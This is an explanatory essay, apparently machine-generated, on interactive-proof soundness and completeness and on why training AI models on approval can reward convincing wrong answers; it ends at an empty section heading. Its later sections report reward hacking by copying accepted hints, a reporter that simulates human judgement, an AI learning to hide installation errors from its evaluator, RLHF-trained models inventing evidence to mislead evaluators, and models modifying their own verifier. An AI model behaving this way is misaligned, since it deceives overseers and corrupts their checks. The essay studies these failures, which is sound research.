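# Convincing a verifier versus being correct: soundness, completeness and training on approval

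## Correctness, approval, completeness and soundness

Developers train many AI models on approval. A checker accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. The checker may be a person, another trained model or a computer program. The reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the answer, and a checker can accept a wrong one. Computer scientists studied a closely related problem in the 1980s, when they asked how a slow computer could verify answers from a far more powerful but untrusted one. Their theory of interactive proofs precisely defines two properties a checker should have. Roughly, completeness means that right answers can pass the check, and soundness means that wrong ones cannot.

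The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from the same theory. The prover produces an answer, with or without a supporting argument, and tries to get the verifier to accept it or score it highly. A verifier that is a person or a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to write text) is usually called a *judge*. *Approval* is the verifier's acceptance or score when it serves as the training reward. An answer is *correct* if it is true or meets the real requirement of the task, regardless of how any verifier judges it.

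Suppose a conference organiser asks a language model for a timetable. The model returns one with a claim that it has no conflicts, meaning that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once and no room holds two talks at once. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a similar case to study how a person can check a model's work. The timetable either has a conflict or doesn't, and the organiser, who is short of time, either accepts it or sends it back, so there are four possible outcomes.

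| | Organiser accepts | Organiser rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict (correct) | A good timetable goes to the printer | A good timetable goes in the bin |
| Conflict (wrong) | Two talks collide on the day | The organiser has caught the error |

If her verdict is also the reward, say 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the model earns 1 anywhere in the left column and 0 anywhere in the right one. The row can affect the reward only through how she checks.

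One way to check a timetable, from Zhang and colleagues, is to list the J requirements it must meet to be conflict-free (this speaker is free at ten, that room is free at eleven), pick one at random and compare it with fixed records. A timetable with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, which is only one in sixty when there are 60 requirements. But the organiser picks the requirement after the timetable is final, and nothing the model writes in its defence changes this minimum. An organiser who skims the timetable for an overall impression may well catch more conflicts in practice, but she cannot guarantee a minimum probability of catching one.

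### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, began from the difference between a proof written in a book and one explained in class. A written proof must answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer has a much easier job because the audience can interrupt at the crucial points. In their model the prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim. The verifier does not trust the prover, but it can question the prover and toss coins whose results it keeps secret.

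László Babai independently developed a similar model, in which a King Arthur with limited patience questions the wizard Merlin, who can see how Arthur's coins land. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted". For Babai and Moran (1988), a proof is "a process of convincing a distrustful party" rather than a sequence of symbols. The theory is interesting for how it rules out mere persuasion, even though this definition sounds close to it.

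An example from the 1985 paper, simplified here to small numbers, shows how this works. Multiplication modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Among the numbers 1 to 6, the squares are then 1, 2 and 4, while 3, 5 and 6 are not squares. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier picks a random number z from 1 to 6, tosses a coin, and sends the prover z² on heads or 3z² on tails. The prover must then say which side came up. If the claim is true, z² is always a square and 3z² never is, so a prover who can recognise squares answers correctly every time.

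Suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is a square (3² = 9, remainder 2). Both z² and 2z² are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so the message reveals nothing about the coin flip. However powerful the prover is, it can only guess, and it guesses right half the time. After n such messages, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The squares modulo 7 are easy to list by hand, but the protocol also works for a modulus of several hundred digits whose factors the verifier does not know, where there is no known fast way to tell squares from non-squares.

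The general definition has two conditions. Let L be the set of true claims of some kind, x a particular claim, V the verifier, and ε and δ two small error probabilities.

- Completeness: *there is* a prover P such that, for every x in L, V accepts x after exchanging messages with P with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Soundness: *for every* prover P\* and every x not in L, V accepts x after exchanging messages with P\* with probability at most δ.

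*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, journal version) requires both errors, rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one, to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/|x| as the length |x| of the claim grows. The exact thresholds matter little, because a verifier can repeat the conversation and take a majority vote to make both errors as small as needed. *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) therefore uses acceptance probabilities of at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones.

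Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that completeness requires only one prover that succeeds, while soundness is a claim about all provers, including those that nobody has built or thought of. Completeness can be established by describing a single prover and showing that it succeeds. A long record of failed attempts to fool the verifier does not establish soundness, but a single prover that succeeds more often than the stated error allows refutes it. Establishing soundness takes a reason that applies to any prover, such as the fact that the message carries no information about the coin. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need not know which machine it is interacting with, and only has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

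Furer and colleagues observe that the prover is in a sense responsible for completeness and the verifier for soundness, and they prove that the two conditions behave differently. Any claim that has an interactive proof also has one with perfect completeness, in which the verifier never rejects a true claim from an honest prover. Perfect soundness means that no false claim can be accepted, whatever the coin tosses. A single accepting conversation, including its coin tosses, then amounts to an ordinary written proof that anyone can check afterwards. So perfect soundness is possible only for claims with short written proofs (the class that computer scientists call NP), and a verifier that goes beyond them must have some chance of accepting a false claim.

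### Checking a matrix product

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check matrix multiplication that is simple enough to follow by hand. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an untrusted prover claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B. Freivalds' method lets the verifier check this claim without multiplying A by B. As described in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes by Alexandrova and Lei (2013), the verifier draws a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if the two are equal. It computes Br first so that it only ever multiplies a matrix by a single column.

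Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover claims (19, 22) and (43, 51), so one entry is wrong. There are four possible vectors r, all equally likely:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accepts |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejects |
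| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejects |

The test catches this false claim with probability exactly 1/2. For other false claims the probability can be higher, but it is never lower. Let D = AB − C. If the claim is false, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. With every entry of r except the j-th fixed, row i of Dr is that non-zero entry times rⱼ, plus a constant, which is zero for at most one value of rⱼ. Since rⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test misses the error at most half the time. A true claim always passes, so the test is perfectly complete, and its soundness error is at most 1/2.

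A single test can accept a false claim with probability up to 1/2, so the verifier draws k random vectors and accepts only if every test passes. Because the draws are independent, a false claim passes all k tests with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for twenty tests. For two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one test takes three million and twenty take sixty million. Recomputing one randomly chosen entry of C would take even less work, but it would find a single wrong entry only once in a million tries. Freivalds' test does better because its random vector mixes a whole row of entries into each comparison. Babai and Moran consider a similar test for prime numbers, repeated 1,000 times, and point out that an error with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is far less likely than a series of hardware failures.

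The verifier has to toss the coins itself, after the prover has committed to C. Suppose it always used r = (1, 1), which amounts to comparing row sums. A prover who knew this could change the second row of the true product from (43, 50) to (44, 49). The row would still add up to 93, so the false claim would pass however many times the check was repeated. With a random r, the same forgery fails half the time, like any other.

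### Convincing one verifier

Suppose the verifier is instead a grader, human or machine, who reads the worked solution that comes with the matrix and scores it on clear layout, steps that seem to follow, and a confident tone. The grader will not redo the arithmetic for large matrices, and a solution that arrives at 51 can read as well as one that arrives at 50. Asking the same grader twenty times does not help either. Repeating Freivalds' check helps because a false product fails each run at least half the time, however the prover presents it, but the grader's score has no such connection with the product.

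Graders in actual use are better than this caricature, since they do respond to many errors, but they lack a bound on the chance of accepting a wrong answer that holds whatever the prover writes. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that language-model judges agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Zhang and colleagues also cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

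An output is *convincing to a verifier V* if V is likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. The same false matrix, with the same polished solution around it, can be very convincing to the grader, pass one Freivalds test half the time and almost never pass twenty. Correctness depends only on the claim and the facts. When training rewards a prover with V's approval, its outputs become more convincing to V, and whether they also become more correct depends on V.

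Completeness and soundness are separate requirements, and a verifier can meet one and fail the other. The row-sum check accepts every true product but also any forgery whose changes cancel out, so it is complete but unsound. An organiser who accepts only timetables in which no two talks overlap will never accept a conflict, but she also rejects every good timetable with parallel sessions, so she is sound but incomplete. Either property means little without the other, since a verifier that accepts everything is perfectly complete and one that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

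Completeness is also weaker than it may sound. It requires only that some prover can get each correct claim accepted, and the prover being judged may not be that one. A judge who rejects untidy solutions can still be complete, because a tidy prover could get every correct claim accepted, yet the same judge can reject half the correct answers that a particular model writes.

The classical conditions also assume that the verifier carries out each check without error. This is true of a program comparing two columns of numbers, but a tired person may make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues add a separate bound on how often the human executes a check wrongly and include it in their guarantee.

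### Against which provers

The original definition of soundness covers every possible prover. Many useful systems offer a weaker guarantee, which can be specified by naming the *prover class*, the set of provers the soundness claim covers.

Cryptographers often settle for soundness against provers with limited computing power. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, calls a protocol a proof if it is sound against unlimited provers and an *argument* if it is sound only against limited ones. In an argument, false statements may have "proofs" that the verifier would accept, provided that finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation. For example, the protocol may use a cryptosystem so that a prover can cheat if and only if it can break the code. This guarantee depends on an assumption about what is hard to compute, and a large enough advance in computing or mathematics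 could void it. The coin game with squares needs no such assumption, because no amount of computing can recover a coin toss from a message that is independent of it.

In machine learning the class of provers is often narrower still. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, consider yes-or-no questions in which the prover always argues for "yes", even when the true answer is "no". They fix a set of provers and require that at least one of them lead the verifier to answer every question correctly, and that none of them ever lead it to a false "yes". They also restate these conditions in classifier terms, where completeness means that perfect recall is possible (with the right prover, the verifier finds every true "yes") and soundness means that perfect precision is guaranteed (with any prover in the set, every "yes" from the verifier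 is true).

The set of provers might contain all neural networks of a given size, or all those that a given training method can reach, and the verifier may itself be a trained network. Such verifiers usually have no proof of soundness. Instead, the evidence comes from researchers who trained provers against the verifier and found that they failed to convince it of false claims. These results are informative about similar provers, but a larger model or a longer search might still succeed.

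Enlarging the prover class makes soundness harder to satisfy because the verifier must withstand more provers. It makes completeness easier because completeness requires only one helpful prover, and a larger class has more candidates. A soundness claim is therefore hard to evaluate unless it names the prover class. If that class is "models available today", the claim may not hold for later models.

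Accuracy on a test set, the figure developers report most often, is an average for one distribution of questions and one source of answers. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture given at MIT, explains that even if a question-answering model is shown to be right on 99 per cent of inputs from some distribution, this gives no grounds for trusting its answer to a particular question. Soundness, by contrast, covers each false claim separately and every prover in the class.

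The same distinction applies to verifiers, and the matrix checks show how much the two measures can differ. Take a test set of false products, each with a single mistyped entry. The row-sum check catches all of them, because a single wrong entry always changes a row sum, while one Freivalds test catches half. A verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers from a stated source that it accepts. For the row-sum check, this rate is 0 when the source is careless typing and 1 when the source is a prover that makes its errors cancel. For a single Freivalds test, the rate is at most 1/2 for any source, and twenty tests lower that bound to less than one in a million.

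## Why approval alone cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers from a particular source that it accepts, and training on approval keeps changing the source. A right answer and a wrong one with the same verdict earn the same reward, so after each round the model tends to write more of what the verifier accepted, whether right or wrong, and less of what it rejected.

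### Two ways to raise approval

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and b its false-positive rate on the model's wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The developer sees only the total. Splitting it into its two terms requires *correctness labels*, which are trusted judgments, from a source other than the verifier, about whether each answer is right.

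Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The table compares this model with three that training might produce from it.

| | p | a | b | Approval | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 73% |
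| More answers are correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 91% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 57% |
| Fewer answers are correct, and wrong ones are much more convincing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 22% |

Approval is 0.70 both for the model that became more accurate and for the one that only became more persuasive. The least accurate model has the highest approval. Presenting correct answers better also increases approval by raising a, but even a perfect a would lift approval only from 0.55 to 0.65.

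The formula also gives the size of each incentive. Raising p by one percentage point adds a − b points of approval, and raising b by one point adds 1 − p. At the starting point both come to half a point, so accuracy and persuasion are equally rewarded. Once b has risen to 0.6, a further point of accuracy adds only 0.2, while a further point of persuasion still adds 0.5. If p has risen to 0.8 instead, a further point of accuracy adds 0.5 and a further point of persuasion adds 0.2. Raising either one therefore makes raising it further relatively more rewarding. Real training does not change p and b independently, and how easily it can change each depends on the model and the task, but nothing in the reward favours raising p over raising b.

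### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tested this on a task where every right answer was known. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a language model's answers and the model is rewarded according to the program's verdicts. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a string of six digits to convert. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 22, then 121122 becomes 122212122222. The answer always has twelve digits, each 1 or 2.

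The verifier compares only the last two digits with the right answer. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible answers, it accepts the 1,024 that end in the right two digits, only one of which is right. It never rejects the right answer, so it is perfectly complete, but it is far from sound. It accepts about a quarter of random wrong answers, and every wrong answer from a prover that works out the last two digits and fills in the rest carelessly.

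Moya and colleagues also put a hint in every prompt, a wrong answer with the right final pair, so a model could earn the full reward by copying it. They first showed Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit, so it initially produced all three. They then ran twenty rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round the model wrote a group of eight answers to each of two prompts, and training increased the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. If a group contained four correct solutions and four copied hints, all eight scored 1, so that group had no effect on the model.

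The experiment used two starting mixtures, and the table gives average results on test prompts over five runs of each.

| | Accepted | Right | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% rejected answers in the mixture, before | 80.5% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| 20% rejected answers in the mixture, after | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| 40% rejected answers in the mixture, before | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| 40% rejected answers in the mixture, after | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |

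In the formula, a was 1 throughout. For the mixture with 40 per cent rejected answers, b rose from 0.56 to 0.99 while p fell from 0.31 to 0.02. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen the model apparently improve from 70 to 99 per cent.

Correct solutions and copied hints earned the same reward, yet the copied hints took over. The simplest model in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a model chooses among three answers: a right one, an accepted wrong one and a rejected one. It gives each answer a score, and a higher score makes an answer more likely. Training on approval raises the score of each accepted answer in proportion to that answer's current probability times the probability of rejection. With the starting figures from the third row, this product is 0.305 × 0.305 ≈ 0.09 for the right answer and 0.391 × 0.305 ≈ 0.12 for the accepted wrong one, so the wrong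 answer starts out more likely and its lead grows.

Larger models need not behave this way. In the general analysis by Moya and colleagues, two effects determine whether errors become a larger share of the accepted answers. One always favours errors, and it gets stronger as their share grows. The other can work in either direction, depending on whether the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely. In simulations with a simpler learner, approval rose whatever the starting mixture. When 10 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose as well. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning.

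The digit experiment makes failure easy. Its designers taught the model to copy hints and then supplied a hint that the verifier would accept. The results show that approval can rise while correctness falls sharply, but they are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Moya and colleagues also cite a less artificial case from Helff and colleagues (2026). Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but many instead listed each example's label. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

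### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a careful developer will notice the problem, even with a record of every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and update from training.

Their proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the task requires only the last two digits, so every accepted answer is right. In the other, it requires all twelve. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so if the random choices are also the same, the two training runs are identical at every step. Any alarm based on the training records therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of detecting accepted errors when they exist equals its chance of a false alarm when they do not.

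A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot tell which ones from the approval record alone. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped across all the accepted answers, the record would be the same, so any guess about a particular answer would be correct under one labelling and incorrect under the other. Automatic corrections also fail, because a change that suppresses errors under one labelling suppresses right answers under the other. A common safeguard, penalising the model for straying too far from its starting behaviour, limits how much the model changes but cannot guarantee that the change is for the better.

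These results concern what the record alone can guarantee. Anyone who reads a prompt and applies the replacement rule can see that a copied hint is wrong, because they know what the task requires and can rule out the possibility that only two digits count. This is easy for twelve digits, but it gets harder as tasks approach the limit of what the checker can do unaided, which is also where developers most want to rely on approval.

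Moya and colleagues then added correctness labels. In each round they *audited* some of the accepted answers, revealing to the training procedure whether each was right. The procedure estimated which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely, removed the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and moved the model in the opposite direction. If the acceptance rate stays the same, any decrease in accepted errors means an equal increase in accepted right answers.

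The model that had ended at 2.2 per cent correct reached 97.2 per cent with audits of every accepted answer. With audits of a random quarter, it reached 95.2 per cent and used an average of 72 labels per run instead of 293. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the labels, since a cruder correction without the removal step finished at 98.4 and 96.1 per cent. The removal step mainly made the improvement happen sooner.

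The labels in these audits were always right and any accepted answer could be selected, which would be true of few real audits. In simulations with a small neural network and a fixed set of audited answers, accepted errors remained common when the set covered only a small part of those errors. The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces during training.

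### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu made this argument before these experiments, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They describe a hypothetical AI that operates the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some approved sequences may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

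An obvious remedy is to ask the AI. Developers could add a component, which the report calls a *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that. The two answers agree in every simple case, so training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the simulator even scores better, since it reproduces the mistake. The two reporters give different answers when the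 AI finds a way of tampering that a person would not notice, and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

In the digit task, the verifier accepted wrong answers during training. The SmartVault case is harder to guard against, because even if every training label is right, the reporter can learn to match human judgement instead of the facts.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain better labels. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then truthfully label what happened. This exposes a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough human who checks for every trick people could think of. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to humans. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* instead discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard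 to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state only as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the video.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately reason about the worst case, discarding a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. This does not mean the failure is likely, and they write that it is not obvious which reporter the training would find.

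### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about a similar worry. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Lang and colleagues drop the usual assumption that these people see everything relevant. Instead, people see only some of it, such as a log file, and form a belief about the rest.

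Let J be the average true value of what a model does, and J_obs the average value that an evaluator would estimate from the visible part. Standard training maximises J_obs. In some situations the evaluator's estimate is too high and in others too low. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If the model with the highest J and the model with the highest J_obs are each not best by the other measure, then going from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J. This increases J_obs − J, so E⁺ must have risen, E⁻ must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that comes with a higher J_obs *deceptive inflation*, and a fall in E⁻ that comes with a lower J *overjustification*. Their theorem says that the model with the highest J_obs must show at least one of them, provided that the same situation always looks the same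 to the evaluator. For answers that are simply right or wrong, E⁺ is (1 − p)·b and E⁻ is p·(1 − a), and the equation becomes the approval formula with p subtracted from both sides.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI installs graphics software on a user's computer while the evaluator reads the log, and the AI can add an instruction that discards error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the AI skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a missing entry above an error message, so training teaches the AI to hide errors. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the AI switched to hiding errors at exactly the level of trust that the theory predicts.

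Overjustification appears when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. An AI with a sceptical evaluator learns to print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues tested whether training can correct for what the evaluator cannot see. They used four small settings and gave the training procedure an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. In three settings, the corrected procedure found the best behaviour where the standard one had not, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppresses error messages, so comparing logs cannot reveal how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

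The correction also needs a description of human beliefs that nobody has for a realistic task. The theory optimistically assumes that evaluators judge competently whatever they can see, so Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### When approval is enough

If b is zero, approval is simply p·a, and a model can raise it only by getting more answers right or by presenting right answers better. Approval is therefore a safe training signal if the verifier accepts no wrong answer that training could lead the model to produce. This condition is weaker than soundness against every prover, because it doesn't cover answers the model will never reach. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of experiments with faulty verifiers, finds that a model can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it.

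Random errors do less harm. If a verifier reverses its verdict with probability e whatever the answer says, then a is 1 − e and b is e, and the model cannot raise b by writing differently. Approval still rises with accuracy at a rate of a − b = 1 − 2e, which is positive when e is below one half. An experiment in the survey roughly fits this. With up to 40 per cent of verdicts flipped, training was slower or somewhat worse, and at 50 per cent it achieved nothing, although one model collapsed at 30 per cent.

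Repeating Freivalds' test for matrix products can make the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as needed. Many programs that look equally exact have weaker guarantees. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines verifiers that silently accept wrong answers, and points out that a model can find such a flaw through repeated rewards, without seeing the verifier's code. Its tests use a stricter verifier for comparison, and it cautions that zero false positives on the generated cases does not mean zero on all possible answers. Training searches at length through answers that testers did not think of. The survey includes a deterministic logic checker whose rewards began to drift away from true performance after about 250 training steps.

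A verifier can also check the wrong thing accurately. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies models that explain decisions made by rules written as computer code. A verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. Soundness for the decision therefore does not protect a user who relies on the explanation. The paper also tested a verifier whose copy of the rules was out of date by one rule, and it decided wrongly in about a tenth of 124,416 possible cases.

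Training on approval can also work with an unsound verifier, if the model finds right answers more easily than convincing wrong ones. Training then raises p faster than b, and as p grows, a higher b affects fewer answers because fewer are wrong. This is plausible when the model can nearly do the task already and the verifier catches most of its mistakes, as in the simulation that began with 10 per cent of accepted answers wrong.

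It becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. A difficult problem may have one right answer and thousands of wrong ones that a hurried reader would accept, and the human study in the next section tests this situation. The survey also describes experiments in which a model could modify its own verifier. Early attempts failed and the model stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

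The balance can also tip partway through training while approval keeps rising, as happened in the simulation that began with 30 per cent of accepted answers wrong.

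## Training on human approval: a study and its re-examination

Moya and colleagues chose their verifier's flaw in advance and put the tempting wrong answer in the prompt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at getting wrong answers past people, even when no developer intends that. They trained models in what they considered the standard way, on tasks with known right answers, and then paid people to judge the results.

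Having people rate every answer a model writes during training would cost too much, so developers collect a batch of human ratings, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. Wen and colleagues expected a reward model to share the raters' weaknesses. A model that learned to exploit it might also fool people who had played no part in the training.

### Two tasks and their rewards

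The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one, so a random guess would be right half the time. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote the programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

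They tried two reward models on the reading task. The task-specific one learned from human judgments of answers and arguments, collected in earlier research on debates about QuALITY. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and choose the better reply.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the second task, so they first ran a pilot study of how people check code. Evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Human verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The correlation with the reward was almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

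After training, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Each reader saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Each programmer had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. Evaluators earned more money for right verdicts than for wrong ones. They judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one, and nobody judged the same question twice. The study took 150 hours of human work.

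### What the evaluators accepted

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

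The paper's abstract reports that false positives rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60 per cent more often on each task. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it missed. In the approval formula, *b* rose while *p* hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

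Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result, but the error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the evaluators in the three set-ups, in the order of the table. The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. Readers used their full three minutes on both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

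Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and supported it with invented statistics that looked authoritative. In one programming example, the starting model's wrong program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear, so evaluators could easily find the faulty function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of those tests. Its nested loops were hard to follow, so the evaluator resorted to writing tests, and the program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

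In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness went up, and the false-positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, presumably because the reward had not encouraged good arguments. The researchers also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that others had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this study.

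### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on the study and began by rerunning its code on the reading task with the general reward model. At first they got the same pattern, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models answered with a single letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. The published starting model already answered "B" to 88.5 per cent of questions.

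Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o, a larger language model, whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training questions and 86.4 per cent of the validation questions. Given the full stories, GPT-4o answered 95 and 92 per cent of the questions correctly, so its judgements are some evidence. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only about 56 or 57 per cent, so the training could hardly have improved accuracy much, whatever reward it used.

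The reward model received even less than the answering model. It saw the question, the two options and the answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned to score without the stories, so neither reward model could tell a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix table in the original paper lists the models' inputs without mentioning a story, but a reader could easily take that as shorthand, because the answering model did receive part of one. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the cuts or the missing story.

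Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness under the true reward as a sign that their training code worked. The rise does suggest that the learning procedure worked, but the reward in that experiment came from labels made by people who had read the whole story, so the result could not show what a reward model without the story would do.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, so they switched to the 8B version of Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000. They had the answering model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model chose first and justified its choice afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to follow the earlier debate research, in which a program marks whether each quotation appears in the story.

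With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 per cent to about 72 per cent, though the published training curve runs from 36 to 70 per cent. The original model's accuracy had gone from about 52 per cent to about 50.

In one more run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text seems to account for most of the gain. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The difference is probably due to the newer model or the new prompts, but the re-examination did not test which. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or a modest change to the prompts.

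### What the re-examination leaves open

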